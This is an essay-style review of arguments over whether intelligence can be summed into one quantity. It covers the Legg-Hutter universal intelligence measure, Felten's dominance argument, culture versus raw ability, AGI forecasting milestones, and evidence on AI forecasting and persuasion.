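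Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a total starts from their definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They call intelligence more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Humans do well in a narrow range of possible environments and would fail almost at once in the deep sea or interstellar space. If we count only the environments that humans care about, we favor human strengths. To count them all, we have to decide how to divide them into kinds and how much each kind matters, and they see no non-arbitrary way to do either.

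They do not construct two equally plausible scoring systems and show that these give conflicting results for actual minds. They also accept that a total loses a lot of information only to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, and scores on many human mental tests are strongly correlated.

### Whether humans are general at all

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including the leading AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues against using human intelligence as the standard of generality, which would be one way to avoid the problem of weights. It argues that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. Its main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, but ordinary computers play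 far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially hard. The paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that human brains are extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this. They reply that even if it is true, people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

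Both sides have a point, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a rule gives a yes-or-no verdict on a case based on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such rules, or about 10³⁰⁸, but a person with a notebook could learn any one of them, because a table of all the cases has only 1,024 lines. With a hundred questions, the table for an arbitrary rule has about 10³⁰ lines, and nobody could write it down. A person is therefore general in Hassabis's sense with an unlimited notebook, but not without one. The same limit applies to every machine that could ever be built. It shows that human abilities are a special selection from the possible ones, but not that they are a narrower selection than those of a dog or a chess program.

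Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks. This measures something important, but it still requires weighting the tasks. If one system learns chess faster and another learns plumbing faster, somebody has to decide how much each task counts.

### The best attempt at a principled total

A total that counts every possible task equally cannot rank anyone, though it might seem the fairest. Suppose the task is to guess the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, and all sequences count equally. After any opening, half of the possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method of guessing is right half the time on average. Goldfeder and colleagues cite results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, against the idea of a truly general intelligence. A useful total has to give some environments more weight than others.

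Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a principled way to do so in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent, written π, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1.

- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. The environment supplies the rewards, so a game might pay 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
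- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen reference computer. It measures how complex the environment is.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves it.

The weights follow a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. Simple environments count most, but every environment counts for something, so an agent needs to do well in many of them to get a high score. The definition makes no reference to humans. A single formula meets Chilson and Schwitzgebel's demand for a taxonomy and a set of weights. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

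The difficulty is that the weights depend on the choice of reference computer. A card game takes a shorter program to simulate in a language with a built-in command for shuffling cards than in one without. An invented example has just two environments, a maze and a card game. On the first computer, the shortest programs take 3 bits for the maze and 5 for the card game, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. On the second, the lengths are swapped, so the weights are 1/32 and 1/8.

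| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Score, first computer | Score, second computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.119 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.031 |
| R | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.147 |

Q is more intelligent than P when measured with the first computer and less intelligent when measured with the second, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of computer can greatly change the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, because the formula uses the length of each environment's shortest program as an exponent. Any general-purpose computer can run a translator for the programs of any other, so the shortest programs on two computers differ in length by no more than the length of a translator. Computer scientists often dismiss this difference, since 100 bits is almost nothing in a program millions of bits long. But in the formula, a difference of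 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The environments with the most weight also have the shortest programs, so a translator's length matters most for them.

Leike and Hutter showed that, with a suitable choice of reference computer, any computable way of behaving can score close to the maximum. For example, an agent that always does nothing is ideal in an environment that gives reward only as long as the agent does nothing. A reference computer can have a very short program for that environment and long programs for all the others. Nearly all the weight then falls on that environment, so the agent gets almost the highest possible score.

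Choosing a simple computer instead of such a contrived one can give sensible results. Legg and Joel Veness did something like this in 2011 when they approximated the measure using a very small programming language, and more sophisticated learning programs scored higher than crude ones, as most people would expect. But how simple a computer is depends on the language we use to describe it. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to remove this dependence by giving less weight to computers that are hard for other computers to imitate. He proved that this method does not produce a unique set of weights, and he gave reasons to think other methods would fail as well.

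This is good evidence that no total is uniquely correct, since even the most careful attempt to find one requires a choice that the theory doesn't settle. Some totals are still worse than others. Few people would defend a computer that gives the top score for doing nothing, or an IQ test made up entirely of questions about one town's bus timetable. People can reject bad weightings and still disagree about which of the reasonable ones to use.

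Two minds can still be ranked when one does better than the other on every task. R earns more than P and Q in both the maze and the card game, so it comes first on either computer. This was Felten's answer to Kelly. Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject general intelligence as a goal, in effect rely on the same comparison. They want AI that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do", and checking whether a system meets that standard requires a list of important tasks but no total.

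## The case that leading on every ability is what matters

Felten illustrated his reply to Kelly with baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major league center fielder, Felten writes, is far better than he is at each of these skills, so nobody has to weigh running against throwing to say who is the better player. He expects machines to overtake people on one ability after another, with a long period in which each side leads on some.

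A commenter on Felten's post points out that people know fairly well which skills a center fielder needs and how to measure them, but much less about the components of intelligence. The comparison also depends on the enormous gap between Felten and a professional. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with strength in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother on any test, but he might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting weights.

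Some of the people most worried about superhuman AI agree that intelligence has many dimensions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, answers no, meaning that a single number can't describe it. The page also concedes that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either.

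### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, an AI researcher known for the Keras library, had argued that all intelligence is specialized, so that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human is good at being human. Yudkowsky replies that humans have walked on the Moon, which they didn't evolve to do, and octopuses haven't. He is concerned with the practical gap, for example that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and he doesn't mind if people refuse to call the difference intelligence.

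He also uses chimpanzees to test arguments against superhuman AI. Chollet argued that a mind can't become arbitrarily powerful because it always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. But a chimpanzee's mind depends on its surroundings too, and humans still went far beyond chimpanzees. The test can identify arguments that would wrongly rule out that human advance, but it can't show that a machine will go far beyond people.

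Chollet's other evidence was that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same design. Suppose a complex new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would favor the parts only weakly. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species, and the differences between people are weak evidence of what a differently built mind could do. This is a good reason not to treat the most talented human as an upper limit, though it doesn't show how much a better mind would achieve.

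### Whether the human lead comes from culture

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, explains human success differently. In an article by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, he credits "our unique ability to learn from others, not … our raw brainpower". He often cites European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. Sir John Franklin died in the Arctic with 128 officers and crew after ice trapped their ships. Franklin and his men were no less intelligent than the local people but lacked their knowledge of the place.

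Much of that knowledge is hard for one person to work out. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich*, Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste but leaves enough cyanide to build up in the body over years. People in South America developed a long process to make it safe, and when the plant reached Africa without that process, people there fell ill. Henrich thinks the process evolved without anybody understanding the chemistry, because families that prepared cassava more thoroughly were healthier and other families copied them. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes the general idea that many people with fairly weak individual intelligence can, over generations, produce better tools and practices than any single genius could invent.

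If Henrich is right, the comparison with chimpanzees exaggerates what ability alone can do. One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows this. He writes that somebody in 1517 wouldn't recognize the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature. But people in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people today, so the difference is mostly five centuries of accumulated knowledge.

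An experiment with young children suggests that the human lead begins with social skills. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on a large set of tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems with physical objects but far better on social problems, according to the summary in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes one task in which the researchers showed how to get food or a toy out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it. At that age, then, children have a large lead over chimpanzees on only one group of abilities, which they can use to learn many others.

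Defenders of the chimpanzee comparison can reply that learning from others is itself an ability. Henrich told Harvard Magazine (2023) that human cultural capacities are "a specialized product of natural selection" and not a by-product of intelligence. But these capacities are still abilities, so a machine that led on every ability would lead on them too.

Studies of animals support this reply by showing that some culture exists without anything like human power. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to invent. Bumblebees can do this too, according to the title of *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. But *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that chimpanzees build on earlier inventions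 to make tools with more than three parts. The proposed requirements for doing so include the abilities to copy accurately, teach and innovate, but also a large, well-connected population, which is not an ability.

AIs could also have a large population. In the interview, Patel suggests to Henrich that there could be billions of AIs, and that they could copy everything they know to one another without decades of teaching. Henrich agrees that this could greatly expand what he calls the collective brain, a population that shares and recombines ideas. But he thinks billions of nearly identical AIs might have too little variety, since many innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings, and shocks such as pandemics force societies to change. Patel answers that people could deliberately run AIs with many different cultures. Henrich accepts that this might help, but says he has no strong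 opinions on the subject.

Yudkowsky's best evidence on this point is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Human players learn from many past games and from stronger players, and he thinks even the most talented person would lose to a low-ranked professional if they had to reinvent the game alone. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and far surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. A machine can therefore replace at least one body of human knowledge with its own. But Go is an unusually favorable case because a computer can play many games quickly and the rules determine who won, whereas nobody could have discovered the long-term effects of cassava that way.

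He also mentions a chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. The result shows that large groups can be bad at combining what their members know, but not that one mind can do without culture, since Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

The culture objection therefore weakens the prediction about the size of the gap more than the prediction about its direction. Hunter-gatherers and the people who landed on the Moon had roughly the same abilities, so a given lead in ability does not bring a fixed amount of power. But a machine that starts with humanity's written knowledge and learns from it better than people do would still have an advantage over them.

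### Self-improvement without a single quantity

Some defenders of Good's argument that machines could design better machines think it works, in a slightly weaker form, even if intelligence is a bundle of abilities. The argument seems to need a single quantity because "better" sounds like a position on a scale, and these defenders usually present it that way. But the reasoning doesn't require adding the abilities into a total. An AI that leads people on every cognitive task also leads them at improving any particular ability, such as memory or planning, and at getting better at making such improvements.

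The argument becomes weaker if intelligence is many abilities, because a new machine can then improve at some and get worse at others. On a single scale, it is either more intelligent than the last machine or it isn't. But a machine that is better at mathematics and worse at choosing experiments might be worse at designing its own successor. For the process to continue, the improvements have to include the abilities that AI design depends on. Even a machine that is better than people at improving memory may not be able to improve it much further.

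Even if the list of abilities leaves out the mental property that really brings success, such as persuasion or good judgment, companies have a financial reason to build AI systems that have it, because those systems would achieve more for their customers. Companies are unlikely to settle for systems that only do well on IQ tests. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* makes a similar argument in reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had criticized Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. It says that Bostrom cares about whichever abilities let a system solve real problems and influence what happens next, and that other kinds of intelligence presumably matter less.

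This avoids a quarrel over the word "intelligence", but it can make the link between intelligence and power true by definition, as MIRI itself points out in its reply. The argument from incentives also assumes that companies can train P, which is difficult if they can't measure it, and that P is a property of minds. If success depends mainly on money, legal authority or access to a laboratory, a better mind won't automatically succeed.

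### How often one system leads on everything

The likelihood of dominance depends on how the abilities are related. If two systems are drawn at random from the same population and compared on K unrelated abilities, ignoring ties, each has an even chance of leading on any one ability and a (1/2)^K chance of leading on all of them. The chance that either system dominates the other is therefore 2 × (1/2)^K, or 2^(1−K), which gives the earlier figures of 1 in 8 for four abilities and 1 in 512 for ten.

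Now suppose that a shared factor accounts for half of the variation in every ability, about as much as g does in many sets of human tests, so that any two abilities correlate at 0.5. The first system's lead on an ability is then G + S, where G is its lead on the shared factor and S is a lead specific to that ability. G and S vary equally widely. The first system leads on everything if every S is larger than −G. If scores follow a bell curve, −G and the K values of S are K + 1 independent draws from the same curve, so −G has a 1/(K + 1) chance of being the smallest. It has the same chance of being the largest, in which case the second system leads on everything. The chance that either system leads on everything is therefore 2/(K + 1).

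| Number of abilities | Chance of dominance, unrelated abilities | Chance of dominance, correlations of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 2 in 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 2 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 2 in 11 |
| 50 | about 1 in 560 trillion | 2 in 51 |

With ten abilities, the shared factor makes dominance about 93 times as likely as it would be without that factor. People who believe in a general factor therefore have more reason to expect an AI that leads on everything, even though the argument for dominance doesn't require a general factor.

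A large average lead, like a shared factor, can make a lead on every ability likely. Suppose the ten abilities are unrelated, but an AI system comes from a group whose average on each is higher than the human average. If the standard deviation is the same in both groups, the AI's chance of leading a random person on all ten is about 6% when the averages are one standard deviation apart, 44% when they are two apart, and 84% when they are three apart. Felten's comparison with professional athletes involves a gap near the top of this range, while the gap between two rival AI models is usually near the bottom.

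### Dominance as a forecasting milestone

Forecasters have included dominance in their definitions of advanced AI. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines "top-human-expert-dominating AI" as AI that strictly dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely. It must also work at least twice as fast and cost no more than five times as much. Greenblatt originally required it to cost half as much as a human, but he realized that if AI could replace experts, wages would fall and the price of computing would rise until employers had little reason to prefer AI over people or people over AI.

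The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses nearly the same standard. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) counts a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it matches or beats top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". The system has to match the best expert in each field, which is much harder than beating any one person on everything.

Milestones that require fewer abilities may come sooner. Greenblatt later wrote that he wished he had included AI that can fully automate AI research and development among his milestones. He thinks this probably requires less than his dominance milestone, because an AI could do all the research and still be worse than people at something else, such as interpreting images. An AI that leads on all cognitive tasks can also do all of AI research, if cost is no obstacle. Companies also have a strong reason to work on the abilities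 that AI research needs first.

The AI Futures Project forecasts an even narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now doubles the speed of these engineers and that the milestone corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. He expects the extra speed (the multiple minus one) to double every five months, so going from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The current speedup is a rough estimate, and the group's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. One weak ability could matter even for this narrow milestone. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, thinks the trend might slow if AI's judgment and trustworthiness improve more slowly than its technical skill.

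If an AI needs only a few abilities to automate AI research, dominance on a long list of abilities may come too late to serve as a warning. One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that by the time an AI is competitive on the task that suits it least, it will be far superhuman on most others. People who follow Good can accept this, because their argument requires only that dominance be sufficient for surpassing people, not that it be necessary.

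### Longer lists and the word "virtually"

Dividing abilities more finely makes dominance harder. An AI that leads in mathematics overall but trails in geometry would lose its dominance if the list separated geometry from algebra. In the example with a gap of three standard deviations, going from ten unrelated abilities to a hundred cuts the AI's chance of leading on all of them from 84% to 18%. Correlation between the abilities would reduce this effect but wouldn't remove it.

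If abilities are listed in enough detail, the list will probably always include something that people do better than an AI. Another comment on Greenblatt's post gives the example of engineers who know one part of the computer supply chain in great detail. An AI might be unable to do such a job on the first day but able to learn it in a month with their help. Greenblatt replied that he now sets aside narrow experience specific to one job. An AI could also fail to lead on every ability because of the odd mistakes that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect from machines, and still be far ahead of people on nearly everything else.

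This is why most definitions of AGI use the phrase "virtually all" tasks, but "virtually" is vague. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the definition of AGI is useless until somebody specifies it, and compared it to predicting when spaceships will travel at "almost" the speed of light. A ship needs about 50% more energy to reach 99% of the speed of light than to reach 98%, so the meaning of "almost" matters. Nobody knows whether the last few cognitive tasks are similarly harder for AI than the ones before them, but if they are, two forecasters who disagree only about the meaning of "virtually" could predict AGI many years apart.

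Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a numerical standard. A commercially available AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most members of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The definition is precise enough to test, but an AI could meet it and still fail at five tasks in an occupation that has fifty. How much that matters depends on how useful the other forty-five tasks are without those five.

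## The case that even an AI that leads everywhere would have limited impact

An AI could meet the strictest of these standards, with no weak abilities, and still change the world less than people would expect from its scores. Some who expect this argue that progress also requires things besides thinking, such as laboratory results and practical skill. Others argue that thinking itself has a limit and that people are already close to it.

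### Experiments take time

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. His main examples are cancer and aging. He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading every published paper and thinking about it, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Getting the data means experimenting on living cells, whose metabolism runs at the same speed however clever the experimenter is. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

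Simulations only partly solve the problem. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one only by leaving something out, so someone still has to check against real cells whether the missing parts matter. Kelly applies the same argument to Good's idea that machines could design better machines. He says that inventing a new kind of mind also takes data and trial and error.

Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not to produce instant results. The open question is how much time better thinking can save. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium and each test takes a week. A laboratory that tries the compounds one at a time will need about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. A cleverer researcher mixes 500 of them, tests the mixture to learn which half contains the right compound, and keeps halving, finishing in ten weeks. But no researcher can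 guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

Better thinking can make the search in this example about fifty times faster, but no faster than that. Someone who knew enough chemistry to rule out all but 32 compounds in advance would need only five tests, though that knowledge would have come from earlier experiments. Kelly doesn't estimate how much of today's research resembles the ten-year search and how much is already close to the minimum, so we can't use his argument to work out how fast science would go.

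### Facts and unwritten skills

Clifford Sosin makes a related argument in an essay that the economist Noah Smith quoted on his blog, Noahpinion, in 2026. He argues that people know only scattered facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. In mathematics, coding and most office work, AI does extremely well because the gaps are regular and the answers are easy to check. But he thinks most things that matter come from complex systems, where the known facts are a poor guide to the gaps. A smarter reasoner fills the easy gaps better but "doesn't produce new facts".

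Reasoning and facts are less separate than Sosin suggests, because deciding which facts to look for also takes reasoning, as the search through 1,000 compounds shows. But he is right that an AI without instruments can't test anything.

Some knowledge is also missing from the written record. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. Smith thinks that nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how the company makes them so smooth, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, who may not notice that they are using them. He reasons that rivals would have stolen a blueprint or hired a few people who knew the secret if that were possible. An AI that was better than every Zeiss employee on every ability would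 still not know these tricks at first.

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho question a similar assumption behind a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. She expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AIs will leave human experts far behind once they automate AI research, but they doubt that anyone has shown that a shortage of capable workers is the main thing delaying such spacecraft. Some technologies are harder to build than others regardless of who builds them, as a nuclear weapon is harder to build than an axe.

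They don't conclude that the impact will be small. They want researchers to pick one technology, specify the number of AIs, their speed and the machines they control, and estimate how long the AIs would take to build it. The only public example they know of is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labor could build, which he finds could double in size within weeks. His result supports the case for rapid change, but it assumes that the robots already exist.

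### Chollet's upper bound

Even with unlimited laboratories, a better mind might gain little if people already think nearly as well as anything can. Kelly asked in 2017 what evidence there was that humans aren't already at the limit. In March 2026 François Chollet gave a reason to think they are near that limit, in a series of posts that Noahpinion reproduces.

Chollet's reason depends on his definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. If two people reach the same standard at chess, the one who needed fewer practice games is more intelligent, other things being equal. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020) describes this as the rate at which a system converts present information into the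 ability to do well in an uncertain future.

A conversion rate of this kind has a maximum. No method can guarantee finding the right compound in fewer than ten tests, so a researcher who needs eleven has almost no room to improve. Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. He thinks smart humans are close enough to the maximum that further gains would be marginal. He concedes that machines will be faster and have better memories, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

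People who expect a great deal from AI can accept that learning efficiency has an upper bound and still doubt that humans are near it. Chollet asserts in his posts that they are, but he doesn't measure it. An ideal learner would need 10% less experience than a human to acquire the same skill if humans learn at 90% of the greatest possible efficiency, but only a hundredth of the experience if they learn at 1%.

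Towell objects in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a learner can be near the optimum for one class of problems and far from it for another. Human thinking suits problems that break into a few parts, because we can consider only about seven things at once. We can store 500 variables in a notebook, but we still have to think about them a few at a time. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem that scientists with supercomputers had worked on for decades. A protein's shape depends on how a large number of parts all affect one another.

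Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool that people built and use, but this would weaken his conclusion. If AI counts as one of our tools, people with tools may be near the bound only because the AI is near it, so its arrival could still make an enormous difference.

### Errors that nobody can remove

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts chess, where people are limited by how much they can compute, with medical research, where they are limited by missing knowledge. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor argue that many of these tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the task itself, and that people are already close to that minimum.

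Forecasting offers an exact example. A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance of 70% and a forecaster gives it a probability f, the score to expect is

0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)²

The second term is zero when f is 0.7, which leaves an expected score of 0.21. No forecaster, however intelligent, can expect a better score, because the remaining error comes from the event itself. A forecaster who says 60% or 80% expects 0.22, so being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

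Such a small difference can still be worth a lot of money. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who pays 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens can expect a profit of 10 cents, or 17%. If people are usually within ten points of the true probability, a perfect forecaster would barely beat them on the Brier score but could make a fortune betting against them.

The 70% also depends on what the forecaster can find out. A candidate who seems to have a 70% chance of winning based on public polls might seem to have a 95% chance based on better data, and the expected error would then fall below 0.05. More data helps much less with chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days.

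### Forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

Early results agreed with them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared AI systems with professional forecasters in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the AIs scored 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points below the professionals, and only the 8.9-point gap was small enough to be plausibly due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that superforecasters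 still led and that the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101. (The score can be below 0.21 because many questions have likelier answers. The minimum for an event with a 90% chance is 0.09.)

The gap then closed quickly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. By July 2026 the same was true of several models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round of forecasting in 2024, so improving AIs were compared with people who were no longer taking part. The objection matters because the AIs and the humans answered different questions, and the institute had to adjust for that statistically.

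In the Metaculus Cup, AIs and people answer the same questions at the same time. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the questions included oil prices, a hantavirus outbreak and restrictions on data centers, and that the forecasters who were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the cup's forecasts extend only about four months ahead.

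*AI is not normal technology* lists the prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. The prediction has not yet failed as worded, because AI has shown parity rather than outperformance, the cup covered more than geopolitics, and nobody has reported a contest in which AI clearly beat trained teams with tools. But it looks much weaker than it did in mid-2025. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, and a clear AI lead on political questions would refute the prediction.

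AI has matched human performance, but that doesn't show whether people are near the limit of what is possible. If they are, AI scores should level off just above the best human scores. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) offers some evidence of a limit. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions, and none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. The prices may be close to the best possible forecast, or the test may be too small to detect a slight advantage.

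Forecasts of AI progress suggest that people can still get better at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Random errors should fall in both directions, so forecasters can probably reduce errors that keep falling in the same one, unless a single chance cause produced them all. The post also lists kinds of forecast that AI has not yet been shown to make well, including long-term forecasts and forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy.

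### Persuasion experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The best test of AI persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers measured each group's effect against a chat about something unrelated to politics.

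| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

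Hackenburg and colleagues also tested why the AI won. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

Most of these results don't bear directly on the prediction, because changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interest. The last experiment comes closer, since a donation leaves the donor poorer. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. But many donors want to help, so this is still very different from persuading people to do something that harms them. The results therefore don't contradict the prediction as worded, but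 they show that the reasoning behind it doesn't hold for text-based persuasion. Skilled people were not near the limit of persuasion, and an ordinary human limitation, writing speed, explains why the AI outperformed them.

### Copies, speed and data

On Noahpinion, Smith accepts that Chollet may be right about individual thinking and argues that AI could have enormous effects anyway. He gives three reasons:

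- **Copying.** Nobody knows how to raise the number of human minds quickly, but companies can run more AIs by building more data centers.
- **Practical know-how.** A factory could record everything its workers do with cameras and sensors. An AI could then suggest many small changes, keep the ones that work and try again, so that other companies would no longer need decades to catch up with one like Zeiss.
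- **"Cloud laws".** Smith's term covers regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but that a machine can use. Language seems to follow such laws, since linguists never reduced it to simple rules and AI learned it anyway. He suggests that economies or turbulent air might follow them too.

The idea of cloud laws also challenges the argument from irreducible error, because some of what looks random to people may be a pattern they can't see. But Smith offers the idea only as a possibility, and language is a favorable case because there are trillions of written words to learn from. AlphaFold also depended on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, so its success supports both Smith's argument and Sosin's.

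Forecasting provides some evidence for Smith's view that AI doesn't need better judgment to have an advantage. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, rates AI's judgment as generally worse than people's. He attributes its success to speed and capacity, saying it does research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

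Whether Smith disagrees with people who stress a lead on every ability depends on which abilities they list. Most psychologists' lists, including the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, contain speed and memory. An AI that reads faster and keeps more in mind than people therefore leads on two recognized abilities, even if it draws conclusions no better. Chollet's forecast is more modest partly because he doesn't count these advantages as intelligence. People who follow Felten can count them as part of the AI's lead, and the persuasion experiments show that a lead in speed alone can decide the result.

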